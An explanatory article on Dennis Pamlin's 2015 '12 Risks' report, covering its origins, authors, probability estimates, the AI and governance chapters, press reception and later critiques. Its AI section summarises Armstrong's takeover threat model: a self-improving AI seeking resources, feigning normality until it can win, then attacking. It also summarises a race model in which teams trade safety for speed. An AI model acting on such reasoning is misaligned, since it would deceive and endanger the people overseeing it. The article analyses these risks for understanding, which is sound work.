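# Dennis Pamlin and the "12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation" Report

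## From environmental policy to catastrophic risk: how the report came about, 1999–2014

*Global Challenges: 12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* is a report by Dennis Pamlin, an adviser on sustainability, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford. The Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit in Stockholm, published it in February 2015. The report lists twelve dangers that could bring down civilisation or even end human life: extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, pandemics, a collapse of the global economic and political system, asteroid impacts, super-volcanoes, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, bad global governance, and a catch-all category of unknown consequences. It gives a rough probability for most of them.

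Pamlin ran the project and wrote most of the text. Although his field was climate policy, particularly the use of information technology to cut emissions, his experience suited the report's intended readers, who were politicians, executives and financiers more than scholars. He had spent over a decade persuading such people that an environmental problem could also be a business opportunity. He says the report should get people across the world to work together and turn the gravest risks into "a driver for innovation". He had used almost the same words about climate change seven years earlier.

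### Pamlin at WWF

According to his own short biography, Pamlin has a background in engineering, industrial economy and marketing. From 1999 to 2009 he was Global Policy Advisor at the conservation organisation WWF, where he started a trade and investment programme in Brazil, Russia, India and China (he also lists South Africa). He also led WWF's work with companies, especially high-tech ones, "as solution providers", whereas conservation groups more often treat companies as sources of damage. From 2010 to 2013 he directed the Low Carbon Leaders Project under the UN Global Compact, an initiative for business, and he founded a consultancy, 21st Century Frontiers. A profile from those years, Asteroid Day's *Dennis Pamlin*, lists an index of low-carbon development for cities, advice to the EU on public procurement and methods for companies to measure the good they do, but no projects on catastrophic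 risk.

Pamlin (2005), in *ICT and reduction of CO2*, dates the start of the work on information and communication technology (ICT) to 2000. Opinion about its environmental effects was then badly split, according to WWF's *A common sense review of the future shaped by ICT/IT*. One camp expected ICT to solve everything from hunger to traffic, while the other expected faster consumption, new toxic materials and a wider gap between rich and poor. WWF saw ICT as a catalyst that can speed up existing bad trends or help a shift to sustainable development, depending on how people decide to use it. Pamlin applies the same argument to much more powerful technologies in the 12 Risks report. He writes that synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI may solve many of today's problems or lead to catastrophe, and that people need to see that one tool can do both to avoid polarisation.

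At WWF, Pamlin argued more specifically that information and communication technology (ICT) could help the climate most by cutting emissions in other sectors, though its own emissions were also worth reducing. Most discussion of its climate impact considered only the electricity that computers and networks use. The International Telecommunication Union, in *Mitigation*, puts ICT's share of greenhouse gas emissions at around 2.5 per cent and points out that the technology could help to cut the other 97.5. Pamlin supervised a WWF project with the computer maker HP that started from this potential for wider cuts. Its brief, *Identifying the first 1,000,000,000 tonnes of CO2 reductions using ICT solutions*, set a target of about a thirtieth of the world's annual emissions at the time, from measures such as video meetings, home working and better control of heating.

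### What a video meeting saves

In 2006 WWF and ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, published a roadmap by Pamlin and Katalin Szomolányi of Magyar Telekom for cutting the EU's emissions by 50 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Szomolányi (2008) breaks down the total in *Saving the Climate @ the Speed of Light*: 22 million tonnes from replacing 20 per cent of business travel with video conferences, another 22 million from flexible working by 10 per cent of employees, and the remaining 6 million or so from audio conferences and from replacing physical products with electronic services. Pamlin returned to the example of video meetings in 2015.

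The estimate of 22 million tonnes assumes that a fifth of trips are replaced, with no reason given to expect this. A later WWF paper, *Virtual meetings and Climate Innovation in the 21st Century*, quotes the roadmap's full range, from 5.59 million tonnes avoided if 5 per cent of travel is replaced to 33.53 million if 30 per cent is. Both ends work out at about 1.12 million tonnes per percentage point, so the estimated saving is simply proportional to the share of travel replaced.

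Peter James, a professor at the consultancy SustainIT, wrote that later paper in January 2009 with Pamlin's support, and Pamlin wrote its preface. The paper uses figures from the Japanese telecom company NTT to compare a face-to-face meeting with a video call. The meeting, which involved 674 kilometres of air travel, caused 2,000 kilograms of CO2 emissions. A 115-minute video call in its place caused 400 kilograms, a net saving of 1,600 kilograms, or 80 per cent.

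Running the equipment accounted for less than a tenth of the 400 kilograms. The rest came from a rebound effect, in which a company that doesn't buy air tickets spends the money on other things that also cause emissions. James thought NTT's figure was very high and argued that policy could lower it, for instance by making carbon-heavy purchases more expensive. In a second kind of rebound, people use the time they save, or the contacts they make by video, to travel more. In the studies James cites, this created considerably fewer trips than the calls replaced, at least in the short term.

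All of this assumes that the call replaces a trip, which it often does not. Britain's Department for International Development made 4,084 video calls in 2005 between its offices and to bodies such as the World Bank. These replaced at least 735 meetings, or fewer than one for every five calls. WWF reports a net saving of 303 tonnes, or about 74 kilograms a call. Deutsche Telekom's figures for 2004 to 2007 come to about 174 kilograms a call. The journeys differed, so the comparison with NTT's 1,600 kilograms is crude, but multiplying the number of video calls by the NTT saving would overstate the benefit many times over.

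James also acknowledged that, on current trends, video would do little to slow air travel, which forecasters expected to grow by about 4 per cent a year. He proposed that companies pay a fee for each tonne of carbon from their business travel, which would help fund public video rooms, with one site for every million city dwellers. The capital cost would be $495 million, compared with $22 billion for a third runway at Heathrow. China and India mattered most because their people still flew little and businesses there had not yet formed the habit of flying. China had 60 flights a year per thousand inhabitants and India had 20, compared with 2,300 in the United States.

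HP and Microsoft helped fund the work, according to Pamlin's (2009) press release, though it describes WWF and its academic partners as independent authors. HP sold high-end video conferencing rooms, and telecom operators supplied much of the data for the 2006 roadmap. Companies therefore contributed to estimates of how much carbon their own products would save. This does not make the estimates wrong, and the paper discusses rebound effects at length, which would be unlikely if it had been written purely to sell video conferencing rooms.

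### "A driver for innovation"

In *From coal power plants to smart buildings at the speed of light*, written for the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2008, Pamlin and Suzanne Pahlman (2008) set out the general reasoning behind this work. Policy makers usually sort emissions by sector and look for improvements within each one. Pamlin and Pahlman thought this produced mostly small changes. They proposed starting from a need, such as housing, and asking what would meet it best. A building with good control systems could generate more electricity than it used, charge its residents' cars and let them hold meetings from home, reducing emissions in several sectors at once. They wanted the IT industry to lead a transition in which climate change becomes "a driver for innovation and profit".

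They added a table of possible reductions, 250 million tonnes as a first step and 2.5 billion if governments and companies went further, and told readers to treat the rough figures as "inspiration for a vision". Pamlin preferred a rough figure that started an argument to no figure, and in 2015 he similarly presented the probabilities of the end of civilisation as a first attempt that others should improve.

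Video meetings reappear in the report's chapter on how risks affect one another. Pamlin writes that they can lower the probability of a pandemic because people make fewer unnecessary journeys. Fear of a pandemic may also lead people to hold more meetings by video, which would reduce carbon emissions. He notes that such side effects can be harmful too. Careless use of bio-energy, for example, could bring more people into contact with infected forest animals and so help diseases cross into humans.

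This way of thinking may not carry over well from climate policy to catastrophic risk. A company that buys a video system to save money can cut emissions without caring about the climate, but it is hard to think of a product that would incidentally reduce the danger from a super-volcano. Tonnes of CO2 can also be added and subtracted to give a net saving, whereas it is much harder to weigh the gains from a new technology against human extinction. Pamlin knew this, and it was much of his reason for treating the most extreme risks separately from others. The report uses the language of both opportunity and irreversible loss, and he never fully reconciles the two.

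### The Foundation's question

The money and the original question came from László Szombatfalvy, an investor who had fled Hungary for Sweden in 1956. He began buying shares in the mid-1960s with 6,000 kronor, left a finance job at Shell's Swedish company in 1971 to trade full time, and had about 250 million kronor when he stopped active trading in 1987. He was known for his method of calculating risk, which was to study a company closely and then make an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast of its dividends. In a 2009 book, he applied risk calculation to environmental damage, climate change, weapons of mass destruction and extreme poverty. In 2012 he founded the Global Challenges Foundation with a gift of around 500 million kronor, about half his wealth.

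His preface to the report reads like an investor's view of politics. He defines risk as the damage from an extreme disaster multiplied by its probability, and asks, "What level of probability of global catastrophes are we prepared to accept?" He doesn't propose a level himself. He says politicians had never taken up the question because scientific reports and the media concentrate on the most likely outcome. An investor who looked only at the most likely dividend would make the same mistake. He believed that the probabilities of some catastrophes were well above what people tolerate in daily life, where far less is at stake.

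Szombatfalvy's second explanation for the inaction was that global risks need global decisions, and no body exists that can make them. He therefore argued that world leaders should work towards common decision-making, with or without a global legal system, and that companies should make sustainability a business model. Pamlin had been telling companies much the same for years. The report combines Szombatfalvy's interest in who decides with Pamlin's interest in what there is to gain.

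### Bostrom, Baum and the division of the writing

Neither man came from the small academic field that already studied such disasters. In that field, a *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, though writers differ on how serious the harm must be. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed comparatively few people.

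The second term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Pamlin acknowledges that Bostrom's idea, an academic classification, partly inspired the report's central category, "infinite impact", which covers human extinction and a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. But he wanted a practical tool for policy makers. Bostrom was not an author of the report, but he made it possible for the Foundation to work with the institute, where Armstrong was a research fellow. The institute hosted one of two expert workshops in January 2014.

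Seth Baum, who ran an American research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, helped develop the chapter on how to select the risks and gave advice throughout. Johan Rockström, an environmental scientist on the Foundation's board, advised on structure and method.

Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks under Pamlin's direction. Pamlin managed the project and, according to the acknowledgements, "himself wrote and edited the rest of the report". Pamlin's own entry for the report gives his role as "author with Stuart Armstrong", while Szombatfalvy thanks him as its editor. Pamlin was also the Foundation's Executive Project Manager for global risks, although the Foundation states that the report's opinions are the authors' and not necessarily its own.

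The division of work between Armstrong and Pamlin matters most for AI. Armstrong's chapter explains how a very intelligent machine might escape control, a question studied at the institute where he worked. The probability for AI is in Pamlin's separate chapter on numbers, where he describes the figure as a guess by interested experts.

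## Artificial intelligence and bad global governance in the report

Armstrong calls artificial intelligence "one of the least understood global challenges" in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. He had co-written a study of AI predictions and regarded expert opinion as very unreliable. Human-level AI might come much sooner than experts expected, much later, or never. His argument therefore does not depend on a date. He assumes a machine with roughly human skills and works out what might follow.

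### From copyable skills to a world without humans

Each person needs years of training for a profession, but an AI would need training only once, and its owners could then copy it at will. Armstrong thought such copies could replace most human labour and severely disrupt the economy. AI would also benefit from every improvement in computer speed and work with other software more easily than people do, so it could quickly become extremely intelligent in at least one area, such as research, planning or social skills.

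The danger grows if one of those areas is computer research, because the AI could then improve its own design and become better at making further improvements. Armstrong calls the possible result an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in intelligence that neither the AI's makers nor an international regulator could easily control.

What such an AI would do depends only partly on its goals. Armstrong cites a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro on the drives that very different AIs would share. More intelligence and resources help with almost any goal, from proving theorems to making steel, so an AI would probably seek as much of both as possible. Unless its goals specify the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, Armstrong writes, it will build a world without humans, or one without the things that give human life meaning, and it could do so without hating anyone.

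Armstrong also thought extinction was more likely than lesser harm, which sets AI apart from the other eleven risks. Unlike an asteroid, an AI could respond to what people do. It would attack only if it expected to win, and remain a normal part of society until then. If it could bring down civilisation, it could also kill the survivors. This reasoning requires an AI that judges its chances well and can safely wait, but Armstrong's list of possibilities includes AIs that can do neither.

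### If intelligence has diminishing returns

In his notes, Armstrong gives two reasons why the intelligence explosion might never happen. An AI might make a few easy improvements to itself and then find the rest too hard, even with its new abilities. Or intelligence might not bring much power. He doubts that any being, however socially skilled, could persuade 99 per cent of Britain to vote for its party.

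In that case he expected many AIs of different levels to coexist. Mass unemployment could then lead to economic collapse, and armies could use AI in war, though he thought military AIs might have more safeguards than others. The AIs might not remain separate, since they could share their code or agree on a common goal and act as one.

Whole brain emulation would be another route to AI. Researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Armstrong thought these copies would have safer goals than other AIs and be less likely to become extremely intelligent, but more likely to be able to suffer. An economy that ran on them could cause suffering on a great scale, so he listed the suffering of artificial agents as a possible harm even if no humans are harmed.

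Armstrong thought a safe and extremely intelligent AI could deal with most of the other risks in the report. He described research on confining AIs and on giving them goals that are compatible with human survival or that limit their effect on the world. But he counted only three small organisations, including his own institute, that worked mainly on the dangers, while a far larger effort went into building AI.

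### The arms-race model

The danger also depends on how much the builders rush. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

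If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and would now win with a more dangerous AI. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/*en*, where no team has a reason to change its precautions. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/*en*, falling to zero once *μ* reaches *en*. It rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*), and falls as skill becomes more important relative to reducing safety (higher *μ*).

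Knowledge changes this. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if that capability is low. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
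|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. Learning about rivals as well as oneself increases the danger between bitter enemies but reduces it in the right-hand column. Armstrong's summary in the 2015 report gives only the general finding that ignorance is safer. That finding would be hard to turn into policy, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Teams that trusted one another could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow.

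### The estimate of 0–10 per cent

The model does not provide a real-world probability, so Pamlin had to find one elsewhere. He puts the probability for AI at 0–10 per cent over the next 100 years, for both the infinite threshold (damage that could set off a collapse of civilisation) and infinite impact (human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery). The top of that range is 100 times the next highest figure for infinite impact, 0.1 per cent for unknown consequences.

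Pamlin acknowledges that this figure has little support, since the only estimates came from a small group, many of them with "a passion for AI". *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* lists two sources for it: a 2008 survey by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel together with its comments. The range is also of little use for setting priorities because it begins at zero. Anyone ranking the risks by their chance of infinite impact would put AI first or last, depending on which end of the range they used.

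The probability of crossing the threshold covers both infinite impact and disasters from which humanity recovers, so it can equal the probability of infinite impact only if recovery never happens. Pamlin equates the two figures because an AI able to cross the threshold could probably also cause infinite impact, and would escape control very quickly, but an AI able to cause extinction would not necessarily cause it.

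Armstrong's chapter describes several ways AI could cause serious harm without causing extinction. People might contain an attack by an AI that had limited intelligence or was forced to act before it was ready. Mass unemployment might wreck the economy without killing everyone. He also says that general preparations for disaster may help in the aftermath of a conflict with AI, which assumes that some people survive. He claims only that extinction is *more likely* than lesser harm. That would be true if extinction had a probability of 6 per cent and a severe but recoverable disaster 4 per cent, and the probability of reaching the threshold would then be 10 per cent. A range of 0–10 per cent would cover both the extinction and threshold figures, but Pamlin writes that there is no gap between the two probabilities.

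### AI and expert opinion in 2026

Pamlin also wrote that it was "not even possible to simulate a simple version of AI", so data were hard to get. Data on AI systems are now plentiful, though there is still little data on how those systems could lead to extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that the AI company OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts on its progress in mathematics in October 2026. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI language models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Each model could give a probability, an interval and a short explanation, and the probabilities averaged about 10 per cent. These answers are weak evidence about the risk, since the models learned from what people had written about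 it.

Estimates of the risk from AI no longer come from only a handful of enthusiasts, though they are still judgements and differ enormously. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts gave estimates for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Their median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2 per cent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. The higher figure matches the top of Pamlin's range, but for a disaster well short of extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* uses for comparison an earlier survey of 1,321 AI researchers, in which the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Some figures are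 higher because they cover smaller disasters. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put 18 of 24 AI risks above 10 per cent for 2025–2030, where the threshold was a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

### Bad governance as a risk

Many of the choices that would make AI safer or more dangerous are political, and the report treats bad global governance as a separate risk. Global governance is the way states and international bodies manage world affairs, with or without a world government. Armstrong limits "governance disasters" to problems that arise almost entirely from bad policy. These can include failing to solve a solvable problem, such as absolute poverty, or actively making things worse, for instance by creating a global totalitarian state.

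He thought both were realistic. An Oxford research group found that 18 of the 22 countries it analysed had reduced poverty significantly, so continued poverty would be partly a choice. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency showed that a state could already carry out mass surveillance in secret. Armstrong calls such surveillance an important component of potential totalitarianism.

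Neither example fits the definition of infinite impact well. Civilisation has always coexisted with poverty, and a stable dictatorship might keep both its population and its institutions. Armstrong answers that if many generations are still to come, humanity's lasting condition matters more than its condition today. He adds that, under many value systems, failing to help people flourish is almost as bad as preventing them from flourishing. These are reasons to care about bad governance, but they fit Bostrom's concept of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of potential, better than they fit the report's category of infinite impact.

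The report gives no probability for bad global governance, either for crossing the infinite threshold or for infinite impact. Armstrong thought long-term political forecasts were unreliable and prone to bias, especially where people hold strong values. He also saw no impartial way to rank lasting poverty or totalitarianism against billions of deaths. Pamlin adds that there is very little relevant data. He thinks a failed global system would take something extraordinary, because nations guard their sovereignty. But he also thinks it becomes more likely the longer the world delays dealing with the other risks. He doesn't say which consideration is stronger.

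The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked experts the narrower question of how many of the ten largest economies would count as authoritarian in 2040 on a published index of democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among them will have become authoritarian. That would fall far short of a world dictatorship, but the forecast suggests that a clear definition of the outcome would have helped the 2015 report.

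A harder problem is that the measures that could prevent bad global governance could also help bring it about. Armstrong points out that coordination between nations is as essential for bad global governance as it is for good. Sensors and surveillance could likewise support new forms of government or a dictatorship. Some people might even build a world dictatorship because they sincerely thought it was the best system. More cooperation is therefore not enough, and the limits on what a united world could do to its people also matter. Armstrong's one concrete suggestion is wider recognition of human rights.

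### Separate risk or common cause?

Pamlin starts his account of the links between risks with bad global governance, because he thinks it can worsen all the others and they can all worsen it. Poor coordination makes climate change harder to stop, and conflict between nuclear powers makes war more likely. Other links are narrower. AI could design weapons for nanotechnology to build, and nanotechnology could give a hostile AI more tools. Preparations for a super-volcano would help after an asteroid impact, but deflecting asteroids would not help against volcanoes. More nuclear power could limit climate change but also spread the means to make bombs. Pamlin found no earlier work covering the relations between all twelve risks.

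The general claim about governance applies only partly to AI. Armstrong writes that global coordination has clear advantages if there are many AIs of limited power. But if the first group to build an AI gains a decisive lead, that group's decisions matter more than the state of international relations.

It is doubtful whether governance belongs on the same list as the other risks if it affects nearly all of them. Pamlin gives nuclear war a 5 per cent chance of crossing the infinite threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that good and bad governance are equally likely, and that the chance of such a war is 2 per cent under good governance and 8 per cent under bad. The average is 5 per cent, and four of those five points come from the bad-governance case. Including those wars in a separate figure for bad governance would count them twice. Bad governance overlaps with global system collapse in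 a similar way, since Armstrong names a collapse of the world system as the most direct way for a governance disaster to kill large numbers of people.

A common cause also changes the total probability, even when no risk is counted twice. Two independent risks of 5 per cent each give a 9.75 per cent chance that at least one happens and a 0.25 per cent chance that both do. If the same failure of governance always caused both together, the chance of at least one and the chance of both would each be 5 per cent. Adding up the report's figures would therefore overstate the chance of at least one disaster and fail to show the chance of several at once. It would be clearer to treat a lasting dictatorship as a separate outcome and the failure to solve problems as a condition that raises or lowers the other probabilities.

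### Ten ways forward

Pamlin ends the report with ten proposals, most of them about knowledge and communication. He calls for better and more comparable risk assessments, early warning systems, clearer pictures of complex systems, praise for those who act early, and networks of leaders from finance, security policy and law. He also proposes that researchers publish full probability distributions and that decision makers pay more attention to the extreme end.

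Pamlin also wants plainer language. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 0–10 per cent, the same range as his estimate for AI. He objects that nobody would call the risk low if an aircraft crashed on one flight in ten.

A public early-warning system that tracked each AI laboratory's progress would give rivals the information that increases the danger in the arms-race model. It could still be worthwhile if it helped the laboratories reach an agreement and check that everyone kept to it.

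The last two proposals concern institutions. A Global Risk and Opportunity Indicator, within the UN system, would track each extreme risk and the connections between them. It would also show who was raising or lowering a risk, who would suffer and who would benefit. This is the most political of the ten ideas, because it would name governments and companies alongside the dangers they create. The indicator would also need to account for the overlap between governance and the other risks.

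A Global Risk Organisation would coordinate probability estimates, early warning, solutions and legal development. Pamlin suggests beginning with a centre that gathers knowledge and drafts proposals but has no mandate to carry them out. States would find such a centre easier to accept, and it could hardly become a world dictatorship. But it would not resolve Szombatfalvy's complaint that no body could make global decisions, because it would have no power to make them.

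## Reception and later work, 2015–2026

### Press coverage in February 2015

In *Twelve ways the world could end* (February 2015), Clive Cookson quotes Pamlin as wanting to "get policy makers talking" but not to "be accused of scaremongering". Journalists took up the report at once, but several misattributed it. IBTimes UK credited the list to "Oxford University scientists", and the news site of the computer security company Sophos (2015) credited it to "Researchers from Oxford University". Both descriptions left out Pamlin and made a foundation's report look like a university study. The electronics magazine Elektor, in *Technology's Part In Existential Risk To Humanity* (2015), correctly named both authors and the Foundation.

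IBTimes UK also wrote that climate change and nuclear war topped the list. They are numbered first, but the report groups risks by type (current, emerging, global policy, and "exogenic", which covers asteroids and super-volcanoes) and doesn't rank them. Ranking by Pamlin's probabilities would give a different order, with AI first if the top of its range is used. For the infinite threshold, climate change and nuclear war tie at 5 per cent with pandemics and unknown consequences, though the climate figure covers 200 years and the others 100.

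Cookson credited both organisations but made a less obvious mistake by printing only the probabilities of infinite impact. His readers saw the 0.005 per cent for nuclear war but not the 5 per cent for a war that could set off a collapse of civilisation. He also wrote that the team did "not even guess" at a probability for ecological collapse, although Pamlin had put the chance of crossing the threshold at 0.5 per cent.

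Armstrong told the press that putting the risk of extinction below 5 per cent would be "wildly overconfident". This is hard to reconcile with the figures printed beside his comment, which add up to about 0.14 per cent without AI. Almost all of his 5 per cent must therefore come from AI, or from the three risks for which the report gives no probability of infinite impact.

Cookson would have added bursts of radiation from space and hostile aliens, and suspected that both were more likely than a super-volcano. The report already partly covered hostile aliens, since his summary of "unknown consequences" mentions signals that attract deadly attention from other civilisations. Brooks (2015), in *Nuclear armaments?*, treated the report less solemnly, under the line "I, for one, accept our new robot politicians".

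### Ted Nield's optimism

Ted Nield, in the Geological Society's *Not nice ways to go* (2015), written for the 200th anniversary of the Tambora eruption, found the list encouraging because most of the threats are caused by people, who can therefore do something about them. For the same reason, he thought a climate catastrophe caused by people was preferable to one caused by changes in the Sun.

This is a fair point about asteroids and volcanoes, but the fact that we caused a risk does not show that we can stop it. No single government can end climate change, nor can one team make the race in Armstrong's model safe. Nield partly concedes this when he describes bad global governance as indecisive politicians who fail to face the other risks.

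Nield says that eruptions of the largest class occur about once every 100,000 years, a chance of 0.1 per cent per century. Pamlin's estimate for a super-volcano that crosses the threshold is much lower, at 0.002 per cent. Either he thought that only one in fifty of the largest eruptions would threaten civilisation, or he used a much lower frequency. Readers can't tell which, because he lists no sources for the estimate.

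### Evidence or placeholder?

Rowe and Beard (2018) revealed that gap in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, a working paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They first used the report as a bibliography, one of three collections they searched for estimates of catastrophic risk. They then listed Pamlin's own estimates for ten risks and traced each to its source.

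The support varies widely. They found a list of studies for pandemics but only two risk-analysis websites for nuclear war. The only source for unknown consequences was the 2008 survey that Pamlin also used for AI, in which people at an Oxford conference gave their best guesses. The sources for nanotechnology included an article arguing that there was too little information for a risk analysis, yet Pamlin puts the chance of crossing the threshold at 0.8 per cent. Writing "about 1 per cent" would have made it clearer that the figure was a guess.

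Rowe and Beard distinguish between using a probability to predict an event, to set priorities, and to help people coordinate. Coordination requires the least accuracy, and may need only a placeholder that people accept for the time being so that other work can go on. Their examples include the economist Nicholas Stern, who put the chance of human extinction by the end of the century at 10 per cent. Stern needed a number to justify a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits, and chose one that his audience would not find too low.

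Rowe and Beard don't say which use Pamlin had in mind for his figures. Coordination fits best, since he offered them as a first attempt and wanted to start a conversation. But a number produced for one purpose is easily reused for another. IBTimes UK reported a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century, the same figure that Martin Hellman, an American engineer, had published in 2011. According to Rowe and Beard, Hellman had used a lower bound for only one possible cause of war, because he expected people to agree on it more easily.

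Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, assessed the methods behind 67 estimates of catastrophic risk. They were more favourable to the report in one respect, classing its mixture of literature review, workshops and individual judgement with structured ways of questioning experts, which they rated above simple opinion surveys. But the experts did not go through several rounds of estimates, and Beard and colleagues criticised the "lack of a transparent methodology" for the probabilities. The report gives its inputs and final estimates but does not show how Pamlin derived the estimates from the inputs.

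Both reviews examine the figures as claims and mostly find them inadequate, and neither uses them as evidence of how large the risks are.

Beard and colleagues recommend one of two procedures for any update. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and asks those with extreme answers to justify them. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats, ideally until they converge. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) does not aim for consensus. Experts argue directly with one another, then submit final estimates anonymously, and the organisers combine them.

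Either would have helped with Pamlin's 0–10 per cent estimate for AI. That range could come from experts who are each unsure, or from one group near zero and another near ten, and the two cases call for different responses. Recorded individual answers would show which it was, but not that the experts were right. Beard and colleagues warn that the choice of experts can bias the result and that some participants will adjust their answers to fit in.

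In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published his own table of risk estimates for the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the estimates are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Ord gives 1 in 10 for AI, the top of Pamlin's range, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, close to Pamlin's 0.00013 per cent for infinite impact. But his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is 20 times Pamlin's figure, and his 1 in 10,000 for super-volcanoes is more than 300 times Pamlin's. Part of the difference comes from Ord's definition, which counts any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Still, the two lists disagree on the order of magnitude for several risks.

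### The refinements that the report promised

The report included a promise to improve its estimates through expert elicitation, fault trees and simulation. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards through the events that could produce it. Where several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events having happened. Where any one event would be enough, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one occurs. The tree also shows where a precaution would help most.

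Rowe and Beard describe a 2013 fault-tree study by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, which estimated the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia as between 0.001 and 7 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. If the annual risk stayed constant, the probability over a century would be between about 0.1 per cent and more than 99.9 per cent. Given that range, Pamlin's single figure of 5 per cent for a nuclear war that crosses the threshold looks far too precise.

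Fault trees are also poorly suited to common causes, which was a problem for a report whose authors thought that bad governance made the other risks worse. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks for such cases. Each event in a network has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it, so a single node for governance could raise the chance of both war and a failed response to a pandemic. However, the modeller must fill in every table, and where evidence is scarce, the initial guesses can determine the result. Nobody had yet applied the method directly to existential risk when Beard and colleagues wrote.

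They also still said only that the Foundation might "seek" to update the report. Five years after publication, the Foundation had not yet updated the 2015 figures using better methods, and it had begun to publish a different kind of report.

### From twelve risks to five

The next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), came from the Global Priorities Project, a research group, and Armstrong's institute at Oxford. Pamlin was not an author. The Foundation now calls the 2016 report the first in its series, which leaves out Pamlin's. But PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017) described the 2017 edition as the "third annual report", which implies that Pamlin's was the first.

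The 2016 report still dealt with likelihood, but over a much shorter period. According to BioEdge, it listed natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the most serious and likely threats of the next five years, with AI expected to cause "massive disruption" only "in the longer run". A five-year forecast is more useful to a minister than a hundred-year one, and readers can check it within their own careers. According to the report, an average American was also more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash.

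In 2017 the Foundation added accounts of the official bodies and rules that deal with each risk. The list itself kept changing, as the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks Annual Report 2018* (2018) and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) show:

| Risk in 2015 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Kept | Kept |
| Ecological catastrophe | Kept | Kept |
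| Nuclear war | Kept | Under weapons of mass destruction |
| Asteroid impact | Kept | Kept |
| Artificial intelligence | Kept | Military decision-making only |
| Pandemics, super-volcanoes, unknown risks | Kept | No chapter |
| Synthetic biology | No chapter; biological and chemical warfare has one | No chapter |
| Nanotechnology, global system collapse, bad global governance | No chapter | No chapter |

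The 2018 edition also added solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet. Pamlin was interested in cases like this, where a remedy for one risk could itself become a risk.

The 2026 report no longer lists bad governance as a separate risk. Instead, it reviews the existing rules for each risk and the gaps in those rules. This avoids the double counting in the 2015 list, but it leaves no obvious place for the possibility of a lasting world dictatorship.

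The style of argument has also changed, from Pamlin's percentages to descriptions of what is at stake at different temperatures. The 2026 overview of climate change describes more frequent extreme weather above 1.5°C of warming and conditions unseen for millions of years above 3°C. A government can plan around such thresholds without agreeing on the probability that civilisation will collapse. But the thresholds don't help it decide between spending on the climate and spending on asteroids, which was one purpose of putting all the risks in a single table.

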